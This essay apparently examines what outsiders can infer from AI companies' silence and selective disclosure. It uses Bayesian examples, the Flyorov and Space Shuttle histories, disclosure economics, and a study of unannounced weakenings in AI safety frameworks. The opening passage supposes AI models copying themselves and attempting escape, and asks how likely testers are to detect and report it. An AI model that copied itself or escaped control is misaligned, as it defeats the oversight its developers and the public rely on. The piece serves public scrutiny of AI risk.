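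Suppose an outsider gives a 50% probability to no copying, 25% to clumsy copying and 25% to skilful copying. Testers would find the clumsy kind 90% of the time and the skilful kind 20% of the time, and would report nine in ten of the cases they found. After silence, the probability of no copying rises to about 66% and the probability of clumsy copying falls to about 6%, but the probability of skilful copying rises slightly, to about 27%. The silence is reassuring overall, but not about skilful copying, which would worry people most.

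Silence about a model that came out two years ago is better evidence than silence about one that came out last month, because investigating strange behaviour and getting permission to publish both take time. DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on strategic papers gives some idea of how long a laboratory may wait even when it intends to publish. But the outsider probably cares more about the newer model, and the older model's clean record may not carry over to it.

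A redacted passage does not count as silence. If a company has blacked out part of a report on its models' attempts to escape, the outsider should ask how likely that redaction would be if the copying had happened and if it had not, rather than use the formula for cases where nobody reported anything.

**Receptivity.** Goldberg's friend was well educated and followed the news, but his preferred sources had barely covered the fall in poverty. Goldberg also cites the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who call the bias that arises when someone's preferred news source is selective "partisan coverage filtering." A devoted Fox News viewer might dismiss a reliable report on climate change because Fox never mentioned it. A reader who gets all their AI news from people who find the subject overblown, or from people who find it terrifying, has the same problem.

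Readers can measure how many reports reach them by looking up five dangerous behaviours that companies disclosed last year and counting how many they had already heard of. If a reader had heard of two, and testers find 80% of hazards and report 90% of those, the chance that the reader would have heard about a real hazard is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 29%. Having heard nothing would then lower a 50% probability of a hazard to about 42%, compared with 22% for somebody who hears of every report. Receptivity is the easiest condition to fix, because the reader can search for reports before drawing any conclusion.

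The conclusion that no model has ever copied itself is poorly supported if only the developer could have seen it happen, and much better supported if the copying would have disturbed someone outside the company who was free to complain. For example, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and, according to the historian David Holloway in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), announced nothing until President Truman revealed the explosion three weeks later. American scientists had set up a system for detecting distant tests just in time, and Holloway thinks the test might have remained secret without it. The Soviet government's silence was no evidence that there had been no test, because it would have said nothing either way. Silence from the American government would have been evidence, once it could detect a test and had reasons to announce one.

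People who argue from coverage also tend to stop listening. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, observes that an appeal to coverage can close an argument with very little exchange between the two sides. This saves time when someone claims that the Eiffel Tower has fallen, but Goldberg's friend would have done better to ask where the poverty figures came from.

### Objections that nobody answers

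Specialists may also stay silent after a critic publishes an objection to some claim about AI. An outsider then wonders whether they can't answer the objection or don't think it's worth answering.

The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argued in 2025 that such silence is a serious problem. *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy, 2026) sets out his argument and replies to it. Joshi starts from a view that Ava Thomas Wright found in John Stuart Mill. Laypeople can't assess scientific evidence themselves, so their *warrant* (good grounds) for a scientific belief comes from trusting experts. They can trust the experts only if they are confident that the experts can answer every objection that might undermine the claim. But laypeople can't tell which objections those are. Mill and Wright conclude that nobody should censor objections, even bad ones.

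Joshi goes further and thinks experts must reply to objections in public, even bad ones, because laypeople need to *see* them do it. He thinks experts need this nearly as much, because each is an expert in only a tiny part of a field. A specialist in one area of climate science, for example, has to trust specialists in the others. If experts ignore objections, they damage nearly everyone's knowledge.

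Levy first replies that Joshi's remedy wouldn't work. If laypeople can't tell a good objection from a bad one, they can't tell a good answer from an evasive one either. An expert could answer a devastating objection with confident nonsense and still reassure them. So if Joshi is right about the problem, laypeople have no warrant however diligently experts reply.

This seems too strong. People often learn things from an exchange that they couldn't learn from the objection alone. They may notice that an expert has answered a different question, that the critic has conceded, or that other specialists with no stake in the dispute have changed sides. Levy himself mentions that philosophers have suggested laypeople could assess, among other things, how experts perform in argument. A public answer may therefore be useful evidence even if it can't settle the matter, though Levy's point does show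 that merely seeing a reply is not enough.

His alternative adapts Goldberg's idea. A layperson can ignore an unanswered objection if they are justified in believing that a good one would have had a proper answer by now. This requires justified belief in three things:

1. If the objection were worth addressing, experts would have addressed it.
2. If it were good enough to change expert opinion, it would have changed it.
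3. If expert opinion had changed, the layperson would have heard.

Levy accepts that this has limits. Suppose a video argues that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between 2.45 and 3.98 degrees Celsius, where the accepted range is 2.5 to 4. No newspaper would report so small a change, so a viewer can't dismiss the video because they haven't heard the claim elsewhere. The same is true of a video that gives a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini, because few people follow the subject. Coverage protects the broad outlines of beliefs that matter to public policy, and Levy thinks people need protection most there.

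A harder limit is that coverage depends on how reliable the experts and the news really are, which people can misjudge. Levy concedes that dismissing a good objection to bad science may feel exactly like dismissing a bad objection to good science. He thinks we have to live with this because everyone has to trust experts about nearly everything.

That is a reasonable answer for climate science, which has a long public record. It's less helpful for AI risk, where people disagree about which experts are reliable. Levy argues that anyone justified in trusting the experts is automatically justified in believing his first two conditions, since experts who ignored good objections wouldn't be reliable. But an outsider who doesn't yet know whether to trust an organisation can't use this to find out, because they would have to establish that it's reliable before they could ignore the objections it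 hasn't answered.

### Answers too dangerous to publish

Levy considers experts who leave an objection unanswered because it isn't worth their time. AI experts may also have an answer they won't publish. Suppose a critic argues that AI progress will soon stall because companies are running out of good training data. An organisation might know a method that needs much less data. Describing it would refute the critic but also help every other developer build more powerful AI, so the organisation stays silent.

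Levy's first condition can still be met here. The organisation's staff may have taken the objection seriously and answered it in private, and Levy doesn't require laypeople to see the answer. He even thinks coverage is compatible with some censorship, as long as experts have considered and rejected the censored objections. But in his example, the censors keep objections off social media and out of the mainstream press, while experts can still discuss them with one another. A hazardous answer can't circulate among experts in that way. Researchers at other organisations never see it, so they are in the same position as laypeople, which is close to Joshi's point about specialists.

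The second condition is less likely to hold. Expert opinion improves because people who disagree find each other's mistakes, but here the few colleagues who know the answer may share the same mistake. Another laboratory may already have tried the method and found that it fails with larger models. If that laboratory keeps the failure secret for commercial reasons, neither organisation can correct the other. The critic would then be right, and everyone who thought they had a rebuttal would go on believing it. *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* (Joshi) argues that social pressure can stop people from raising an objection at all, but in this case the objection is public and only the answer escapes criticism.

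Levy's third condition may hold if organisations publish their conclusions but withhold their reasons. A group could announce every six months how soon it expects powerful AI, and rivals would learn very little about how to build anything from hearing that it now expects a longer wait. Outsiders would hear about changes of mind, so long as the group also announced the embarrassing ones. At present, outsiders would miss most such changes unless they were dramatic, for the same reason that they miss small revisions to climate estimates.

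Suppose that, in these conditions, an outsider thinks an objection has a 50% chance of being sound. If it's unsound, the experts have a rebuttal and publish it 80% of the time. If it's sound, they have no rebuttal and publicly concede half the time. They therefore stay silent 20% of the time when the objection is unsound and 50% of the time when it's sound, so their silence should raise the outsider's estimate that it's sound to about 71%.

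Suppose instead that all rebuttals would be hazardous, so experts would publish only 10% of them. The chance of silence is then 90% if the objection is unsound and still 50% if it's sound. Silence now lowers the probability that the objection is sound, to about 36%. An organisation might welcome this result, since it implies that people should trust it more when it doesn't answer an objection.

But the result depends on how willing the experts are to concede. If they would concede only 10% of sound objections, the chance of silence is 90% whether or not the objection is sound, and the outsider learns nothing from it. An organisation that pleads secrecy should therefore expect people to ask whether it has ever admitted to losing an argument. MIRI has at least admitted that its private research programme failed, which makes its silence on other matters a little easier to trust, although it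 is different from admitting that a critic was right about the danger.

The outsider also has to be confident that a rebuttal would be hazardous. It plausibly would be if the objection is about whether a particular technical obstacle will slow progress. This is much less plausible if the objection is about whether powerful AI would have dangerous goals, because answering it rarely requires explaining how to build anything. If an organisation leaves both kinds of objection unanswered, secrecy about capabilities can excuse only some of its silence.

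### Flyorov's missing papers

The most famous correct inference from silence in this area concerns the atomic bomb. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. After Germany invaded, most Soviet physicists moved to war work, and by 1942 Flyorov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. He wanted the country to resume nuclear research but could not persuade his colleagues or officials. Then he looked through American journals and found that they had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

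Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had helped start the British bomb project, told this story in a 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. He agreed that Flyorov was right to infer a secret project. Physicists who feared a German bomb had withheld their fission papers, and in doing so had alerted a Soviet physicist.

Flyorov was well placed to notice the silence because he knew what the journals ought to have contained. Nuclear fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics since its discovery in 1938, and Soviet physicists used the literature on it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway recalls that two of them had calculated how much uranium a bomb would need from a published paper by Peierls, who had wondered whether he ought to publish it. As Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский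 физик Георгий Флёров* points out, somebody without Flyorov's background might not have noticed that anything was missing.

American physicists might have stopped publishing on fission simply because they had moved to other war work, as Soviet physicists had. But some accounts add that journals still reported progress in other areas of physics, and American physicists had begun to withhold fission papers in 1940, well before the United States entered the war. Suppose fission papers had a 90% chance of disappearing from journals if there was a secret programme and a 15% chance if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio would be 6, which would raise a 50% probability of a secret programme to about 86%.

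Flyorov could infer that somebody was doing secret work, but not how far they had got. Some accounts say he noticed a silence from Germany as well as from Britain and the United States. Germany did have a secret nuclear project, but Holloway explains that it essentially decided not to go ahead with a bomb. Anyone who inferred from the missing papers that all three countries were building bombs would have been wrong about Germany.

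The inference also did not move the Soviet state to act by itself. Peierls thought it unclear whether Flyorov's letter alone would have made any difference. Moscow already had far more direct evidence. According to Holloway, a Soviet agent had passed on the report of Britain's MAUD committee in October 1941, and the report concluded that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet government did not act on it, partly because the German army was advancing on Moscow and partly because Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* says he feared the reports were meant to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. Stalin ordered a small research project only in September 1942, after information about German work had arrived by a different route.

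Beria had some reason to be suspicious, since a single agent can plant a false report. Faking the gap that Flyorov noticed would have required many ambitious physicists to stop publishing. A conspicuous silence can therefore be more trustworthy than a secret document if the people keeping silent would normally compete to publish.

### The Space Shuttle's missing reason

The Soviet Union reportedly made a similar inference about the American Space Shuttle in the 1970s, with less success. NASA had promoted the Shuttle as a way to make spaceflight cheap by flying often. As the story is usually told, Soviet analysts calculated that this made no economic sense. They assumed that the American government wouldn't spend so much money without a good reason, concluded that the reason must be a secret military one, and recommended building a Soviet equivalent to be ready when it was revealed. The Soviet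 shuttle, Buran, flew once, without a crew, in 1988.

The suspicion had some basis. The US Air Force had influenced the Shuttle's design, and the Shuttle later carried secret military satellites. But no hidden purpose emerged that would have made the economics work. The belief that there wasn't one is also an inference from silence, but it has good coverage because thousands of people worked on the Shuttle, it flew for thirty years, and many journalists and historians would have wanted to find the secret. The simpler explanation is that NASA's forecasts were far too optimistic. NASA had expected dozens of flights a year, but the Shuttle never flew more than nine.

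Flyorov had noticed a change. Papers that used to appear had stopped appearing, and few ordinary events would have removed them. The analysts had noticed only that the public reasons for a project were weak, which is common. Suppose a large government project with a secret purpose has a 90% chance of a public justification that doesn't add up, and a project without one has a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, and it raises a 50% probability only to 60%. The analysts' error was to treat the American government as so rational that the 60% was close to zero. (Building Buran might still have been defensible as insurance, if a secret weapon would have been terrible enough. A government can sensibly prepare for something that it doesn't expect.)

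Flyorov's inference could also be checked against other evidence, and the spies' reports confirmed it. The claim that there is a secret purpose nobody can describe is much harder to test. Each year without any sign of such a purpose could mean either that it didn't exist or that the Americans were hiding it well.

An outsider can make either inference about AI. Suppose a laboratory has published regularly on a technique for years, then stops, while continuing to publish on everything else. Its researchers still work there and still want recognition. This silence resembles Flyorov's missing papers, and it's decent evidence that the technique has become valuable or dangerous, although the laboratory may have abandoned it. The evidence is much weaker if the laboratory has restricted nearly all its publications at once, as MIRI did, because no particular subject stands out.

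Suppose instead that an organisation seems far more worried about AI than its published arguments justify, and a charitable reader concludes that it must have better arguments in private. The reader is making the same inference as the Soviet analysts. It may be correct, but only if organisations rarely hold strong views for weak reasons.

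## Reading selective release

Most organisations practise *selective release*, publishing some of what they know and withholding the rest. Even if every published statement is true, the selection can leave outsiders with a badly wrong picture.

### Three heads out of ten

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. A coin is biased to land either heads two times in three or tails two times in three, and both biases are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The problem is to work out how likely it is that the coin favours heads.

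A head is twice as probable if the coin favours heads, so each head doubles the odds and each tail halves them. But the listener also needs to know why the reporter mentioned those three flips. Here are three possible rules:

1. The reporter decided in advance to report flips four, six and nine, whatever they showed. The listener has learned the results of three ordinary flips, and the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1 in favour of heads, a probability of 89%.
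2. The reporter mentions every head. The other seven flips must then have been tails, so the odds are 2³ ÷ 2⁷, or 16 to 1 *against* the heads bias, a probability of about 6%.
3. The reporter picks any three heads and mentions those. The listener has learned only that there were at least three heads, which has a 99.7% chance if the coin favours heads and a 70.1% chance if it favours tails. The odds are about 1.4 to 1 for the heads bias, a probability of 59%.

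Reporters who follow different rules for choosing what to disclose can make the same true statement, so a listener should treat the reporter's rule as part of the evidence. For example, a company that announces three passed safety tests may have named those tests beforehand, listed all its passes, or picked three passes from a long list. The press release would read the same in each case.

Usually the listener doesn't know the rule and has to spread probability over several. If the three rules seem equally likely at first (and a reporter who picks flips in advance picks them at random), the report leaves odds of only about 1.3 to 1 for the heads bias. The probability that the reporter was picking heads also rises from a third to about 74%, because someone looking for three heads to mention will nearly always find them, while three flips picked in advance will often include a tail. *You can't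 hack Bayes's theorem* makes the general point that what we learn from such a report is split between the coin and the reporter's method.

Whether someone speaks at all can also depend on the facts. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides money, and the host then opens another door to show an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door, the contestant should switch. If the host always opens that particular door, whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the one with the money, switching always loses. Someone who offers reassuring facts only to people who have begun to worry for good reason behaves like that last host.

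The strength of the chosen item also matters. *You can't hack Bayes's theorem* considers a propagandist who measures ten features of a product and reveals only the best score. An average product has a true quality of 0, and each score differs from the product's true quality by a typical error of 1. A score of 1 on a feature picked in advance would raise the estimate of quality from 0 to 0.5. But if 1 is the best of ten scores, the estimate should fall below 0, because an average product would usually have a best score above 1.

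Outsiders can reasonably find an organisation's case for AI risk unconvincing even if everything it publishes is true. If the organisation could have published any of its arguments and chose the strongest, a weak argument would count against its case. MIRI's secrecy blocks that inference, since the strongest argument an organisation is willing to publish may be much weaker than the strongest it has. But if the organisation says its published arguments are its best, readers may hold their weakness against it.

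Knowing about filters also makes it easy to dismiss anything unwelcome. Yudkowsky warns against ignoring an argument just because it was filtered. Someone who has followed a dispute for years probably already knows the best arguments for their own side, so a new argument from the other side doesn't suggest that they are missing points in their own favour, and they should give it its ordinary weight. A newcomer who has heard only one side has much more reason to discount that side's arguments.

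Courts deal with selective release by letting two biased sides each present whatever helps them, and Yudkowsky thinks this is almost as good as one curious inquirer when only two answers are possible. This approach works less well for AI risk, because a laboratory may hold the best evidence for one side but not want to enter the argument, and a worried researcher may have an argument they think would be dangerous to present.

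### When everyone leaves out the same things

The coin example has one reporter, but Zack Davis, in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, asks what happens when a whole community reports selectively. If only one person overreports heads, their reports will differ from everyone else's and people can discount them. People lose this safeguard if all the reporters face the same pressure, even if each is trying to be honest. A listener who wrongly trusts a selective source can end up believing almost anything. For example, a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will still produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, enough for a selective reporter to present it as biased towards tails.

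Davis's model has two political factions, Blues and Greens. A third of facts help the Blues, a third help the Greens and a third help neither. People in a Green city may report what they like, but their neighbours punish anyone who reports more than one pro-Blue fact for every three pro-Green ones. The punishments are informal, such as lost friendships and denied promotions. An honest person who reported facts in the proportions they occur would look like a Blue partisan.

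Suppose nine facts bear on some decision, of which three are green, three blue and three neutral. Green partisans suppress all the blue facts. More careful Greens each report the three green facts, the three neutral ones and one blue one, which is the most they can risk. They pick different blue facts, so all three come out, but people mention each of them only a third as often as each of the other facts. Davis measures the quality of the discussion by how evenly people mention the relevant facts, using entropy, a standard measure of spread. A discussion that covered all nine facts equally would score 3.17, while the partisans' discussion scores 2.58 and the careful Greens' scores 3.03.

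The numbers deserve little weight. A commenter objected that hiding three facts that all point one way does more damage than having six fair facts instead of nine, and the measure doesn't capture this. Davis also asks readers to be sceptical of the assumptions, since an author could have chosen them to make filtering look bad.

In the Green city, people mention green facts three times as often as blue ones when there are equal numbers of each. They would do the same if there were twice as many green facts, because the limit would still apply. A reader therefore learns very little about the true balance by counting how often people make each kind of point. Counting how many *different* points people have mentioned works much better, since the careful Greens between them mentioned every blue fact.

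The same advice applies to AI risk. Worried researchers may find reassuring facts slightly embarrassing to repeat among themselves, and a company's communications staff certainly find alarming ones embarrassing. A reader of either group should list the distinct arguments and pay less attention to how often each one comes up. A reassuring point that three worried researchers have each made once, a little apologetically, may deserve as much thought as an alarming one they make every week.

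Davis proposes that people reveal their filter when they can't safely remove it, so that listeners can allow for it. One commenter described their own filter, which was to avoid mainstream national politics online unless the subject seemed especially important. The commenter also said that revealing a filter can be difficult because the list of awkward subjects changes, and announcing that one won't discuss a subject just as it becomes controversial may be risky.

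For an AI organisation, this would mean publishing its rule for releasing results before it has any. If the rule is to publish the outcome of every test on a published list, outsiders can interpret a missing result as well as a reported one. They could infer almost nothing from either if the rule were to publish whatever the organisation judges useful.

### Why secrecy should collapse

Economists have argued that, under certain conditions, a sensible audience can force the disclosure of almost everything without any law requiring it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box that can hold up to 100. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but can't lie, because the seller guarantees any number on the label and the buyer will count the apples later.

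If the label is blank, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and got a better price. "At least six" on a label means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, so the seller's best policy is to tell them the whole truth.

Economists call this *unravelling*, because secrecy comes apart from the top. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, shows the steps with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0:

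1. At first, only students above 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent ones then average 2.9.
2. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 now looks worse than they are, so they reveal their grades too. The remaining silent students average 2.45.
3. Those above 2.45 speak up in turn, and so on until only the weakest student has nothing to gain.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism," assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything relevant.

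If this held for AI companies, outsiders would hardly need to worry about selective release. A company that declined to publish a safety test would look as though it had failed badly, so every company with a tolerable result would publish. But the argument needs all of the following:

- Disclosure costs nothing.
- The audience can verify what the sender discloses.
- The audience knows that the sender has the information.
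- The audience knows what the sender wants it to believe, and is suspicious enough.

Milgrom notes that the buyer in effect has to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." In a second version of the model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable few, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This salesman is close to the reporter who picks any three heads.

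Arguments are hard to verify. Anybody can count apples, but Grossman observes that a doctor might have to give a patient four years of medical training to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers. "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is easy to say but too vague to check. "We have strong private reasons to think powerful AI is close" has the same defect. An organisation with excellent reasons may find it very hard to prove that it has them without publishing them.

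The last condition fails when the sender has several audiences. A company may want investors to think its next model is very capable and regulators to think it is harmless. Silence about the model's abilities then has no single worst interpretation, because the worst news for investors would be welcome to regulators.

### Costs, hazards and senders who know nothing

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure. In Smith's example, if revealing a grade costs a student the equivalent of 0.3 grade points, students below 2.6 stay silent. The silent students average 2.3, which is also 2.6 minus the cost, so a student with exactly 2.6 does equally well either way. If the cost rises to 0.5, everyone below 3.0 stays silent and silence suggests a grade of 2.5. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson 2001) summarises the general result that a higher cost raises the threshold for disclosure.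 Silence is therefore less damning when the cost is higher, although it's still bad news.

How much publishing hurts a company may also depend on what the information reveals. Smith distinguishes news that is good only for the company from news that is also good for its competitors. A company publishes evidence of a lead that others can't copy, because this impresses investors and discourages rivals. It may keep quiet about a large new market or a method that anyone could use, because publishing would invite competition. This could explain why an AI company would advertise a model's test scores while withholding how it achieved them. Readers would see the scores but not the evidence about how quickly others could match or exceed them.

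Silence is even harder to interpret when the information is hazardous, because the strongest evidence may be the most dangerous to publish. A hazard can therefore keep people with the best arguments from publishing, whereas Verrecchia's fixed cost mainly deters people with bad news.

In an invented example, the strength of an organisation's private case for short timelines is scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The organisation wants people to think its case is strong, and readers can check anything it publishes, but reasoning that scores above 70 is too dangerous to release. If only organisations above 70 kept quiet, readers would estimate a silent organisation's score at 85. An organisation with a score of 20 would then prefer to keep quiet too, and so would many others. As they joined the silent group, readers' estimate would fall until it settled at about 47. Organisations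 scoring below 47 or above 70 would then stay silent, and those in between would publish.

An outsider should therefore think there is about a 39% chance that a silent organisation's case is too strong to publish and a 61% chance that it is weaker than published ones. The average silent case scores 47, compared with 50 for all organisations. If only reasoning that scored above 90 were hazardous, the 39% would fall to 22%. Smith describes a similar pattern in a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer, where a company discloses only moderately good news because very good news would provoke someone to act against the company.

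This example leaves out organisations that keep quiet out of habit, and it assumes that organisations with weak arguments know they are weak. One that sincerely overrates its arguments would behave the same way. The example still shows why the claim that "the best arguments are too dangerous to publish" can be true yet do little for the reputation of whoever makes it. To gain more credibility, an organisation with a strong case needs evidence that a weak one can't easily copy, such as a report from an independent evaluator who has seen the private material.

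Unravelling also fails when readers can't tell whether the sender knows anything. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their companies' future earnings. In the version Smith teaches, a manager may have no information and no way to prove it. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no news.

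Suppose a company's score on some safety test is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and half of all companies never ran the test. If readers can't tell which companies these are, a company that ran it will hide any score below about 41. If only a tenth of companies skipped the test, it will hide only scores below about 24. The earlier discussion of silence covered what outsiders should infer when a company's habits are fixed. In Dye's model, companies also adapt their habits to what outsiders infer. The more plausible it is that a company never ran the test, the more bad results a company that did run it can hide.

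These two explanations apply to different holders of secrets. A leading AI company knows how well its own models perform, so doubt about whether it has the information can't explain much of its silence. Smith makes a similar point about ordinary companies, where managers often clearly have the information and cost is the likelier reason for withholding it. Dye's explanation fits a small nonprofit that hints at a secret route to powerful AI, since outsiders can reasonably wonder whether the route exists. The nonprofit could also know something but have no credible way to convey it, a related case that Smith mentions.

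Managers are also franker than the models predict. Smith cites a 2020 study which found that these models can't explain how often companies forecast bad news about themselves. Managers may want a reputation for honesty, or fear a lawsuit if they stay quiet. An AI company that publishes an embarrassing result gives some evidence that it cares about more than its short-term image, so outsiders can be a little less suspicious the next time it stays silent.

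### Are readers suspicious enough?

Unravelling depends on readers who assume the worst. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then had to act on the disclosure or its absence. The experimenters also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and asked receivers what they believed about undisclosed information. This let them distinguish receivers who acted carelessly from those who misunderstood what silence meant.

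Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so secrecy didn't fully unravel. Receivers' actions mostly followed their beliefs, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had withheld unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act. Those expectations were accurate on average, which let senders take advantage of receivers' mistaken beliefs.

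It doesn't take many trusting readers to keep secrecy alive. Go back to the safety test with scores from 0 to 100, and let every company have run it and everyone know this. Disclosure is free and anybody can check it. The company cares about the average opinion of its readers, half of whom treat a missing score as an average score of 50, while the other half correctly work out what silent companies score. Companies will then hide anything below about 33. The silent ones really average about 17, so the trusting readers overestimate them by 33 points. (If all the readers were trusting, companies would hide anything below 50.)

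The most worrying detail for AI risk is that the receivers needed repeated feedback to learn how suspicious to be. Players in a laboratory can find out after each round what the sender withheld. People reading about AI companies may wait years to find out what a company withheld, and often never do, so they have little chance to learn this. On the other hand, a game between strangers leaves out journalists, rivals and regulators, whose job is partly to be suspicious on other people's behalf.

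Readers who are not suspicious enough about what goes unpublished can misjudge AI risk in either direction. They would worry too little if a company hid its failed safety tests, and too much if a campaign group left out its weaker findings.

### How companies describe changes to their safety promises

Selective release is usually hard to measure because outsiders can't see what the sender left out. Revisions to AI companies' safety frameworks are a rare exception. A safety framework states how a company will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what it will do if so. When a company revises its framework, it usually publishes a summary of the changes, but the old and new texts are normally public too, so anyone can compare them and see what the summary omits.

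Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments from seven companies across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what it would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

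In the eight pairs for which the company published an account, 64% of material changes (252 of 392) were silent on the strict count and 30% on the lenient count. The strict count includes changes that the company only half announced, naming the kind of commitment that had changed but not the direction or substance of the change. The other four pairs were all from Elon Musk's xAI, which published no account for them.

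One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for example, once referred to AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates." The next version replaced the figure and the dates with "historical rates," while DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, it explained at length why it had loosened some commitments, but it never mentioned dropping its commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

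Across all twelve pairs, excluding new commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Where companies published an account of their changes, they left out 70% of these weakenings and 52% of strengthenings on the strict count. They omitted weakenings more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs. The reverse was true of Anthropic's first revision.

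| Changes in pairs with an account | Number | Silent, strict count | Silent, lenient count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |

In the lenient column, the gap nearly disappears, and what remains is well within what chance would produce. Companies were about equally likely to say nothing about a change whether it strengthened or weakened a commitment. The difference comes from changes that were only partly announced. When a company mentioned that a group of commitments had changed, it was more likely to make the direction clear if the commitments had become stronger.

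Even on the strict count, the filter has less effect than the gap between 70% and 52% may suggest. Someone who compared the full texts in these eight pairs would find that 78% of the changes to existing commitments were weakenings, while someone who relied only on the clearly announced changes would find 69%. Both would correctly conclude that the frameworks had mostly become weaker. Weakenings were about 1.3 times (70/52) as likely as other changes to lack a clear announcement, so learning that a company didn't clearly announce a change raises the probability that it was a weakening from 78% to only 82%.

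The reasons economists and AI companies give for secrecy hardly apply here. The new text is public, so a full list of the changes would reveal no hazard or trade secret. The company knows what it changed, and the list would take little work to produce and be easy to check. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest, the move to version 3.0. Under these conditions unravelling should occur, with readers treating every unexplained revision as a retreat and companies publishing complete lists to avoid this. Since companies mostly don't publish them, it seems likely that few readers check, or that few of those who check penalise the company.

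That doesn't show that companies were hiding anything. Zhu considers two explanations. The first is that specialised organisations often lose sight of details, so whoever writes the summary describes the themes they had in mind and overlooks individual commitments. This explains why summaries leave out many changes, but not why they leave out weakened commitments more often. The second is that organisations tend to advertise the formal rules they add and say less about those they loosen, which better explains the difference. But the people writing the summary could simply be proud of the new rules, and Zhu makes no claim about intent.

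The study's main weakness is its coding. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Claude models did all the later reliability checks. No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who designed the rules and knew the hypothesis. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study, which is another reason to want human coders, although nothing suggests that Claude's coding favoured the company.

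The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had materially changed and in which direction, but less well on whether the company had announced the change. On a sample of the harder cases, two other Claude models scored about 0.6 against the final codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether an announcement was full or partial, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction. Using the other models' codes changed the overall rates by only a few percentage points.

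The 64% also depends on how finely one divides a document. If each section counts once, and a section counts as announced when the company clearly announced any change in it, the strict figure falls to 49% and the lenient one to 20%. The rules also counted as weakened any commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Leaving out those mixed cases lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%. The statistical test of the gap between weakenings and strengthenings treats each change as independent, but changes in the same revision aren't, so the gap is less certain than the test implies. Nobody has made the same measurement for other industries, so 64% may be normal.

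The finding is about safeguards, which are only one part of the AI risk case. It suggests that a company's own description of its revised framework will tend to make its commitments look somewhat firmer than they are. Outsiders can avoid this error by reading the framework itself. Correcting for evidence they can't look up is a harder statistical problem.

The study doesn't show that any model is dangerous, or even that any company became less careful. A company can loosen a promise because the danger turned out to be smaller, because the original wording was impractical, or because a competitor was catching up. These reasons have very different implications for risk. The company can also keep testing as thoroughly as before without promising to. But if it does test less, it will be less reassuring when it later reports no hazards.

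## Judging whether withheld capability reasoning strengthens or weakens the case

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published a post called "The AI Timelines Scam." (A *timeline* is a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.) Taylor argued that money and other pressures were pushing people to predict an early arrival whether or not the technical arguments supported it. Taylor also described often hearing people worry that somebody else, perhaps DeepMind or China, would soon build powerful AI carelessly. These people believed they had to build it first, and had to discuss strategy in private so that others didn't get the wrong ideas. Taylor thought such claims rested mostly on "scary stories" and had little evidence.

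Readers argued about the post at length in the comments. MIRI had announced its secrecy policy only the year before, and some commenters thought that there were good reasons to expect short timelines but that nobody could safely publish those reasons. Taylor thought the secrecy was itself a reason for suspicion. Scott Alexander doubted that Taylor had shown the direction of the overall bias.

### Alice and the biological weapons

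Vaniver, a MIRI employee giving a personal view, picked up on Taylor's aside that he would have written a very different post, or none, if the technical arguments for short timelines had seemed any good. One innocent explanation is that people write when they disagree and keep quiet when they agree. Vaniver suspected instead that people with one view felt encouraged to express it, while people with the other felt encouraged to stay silent.

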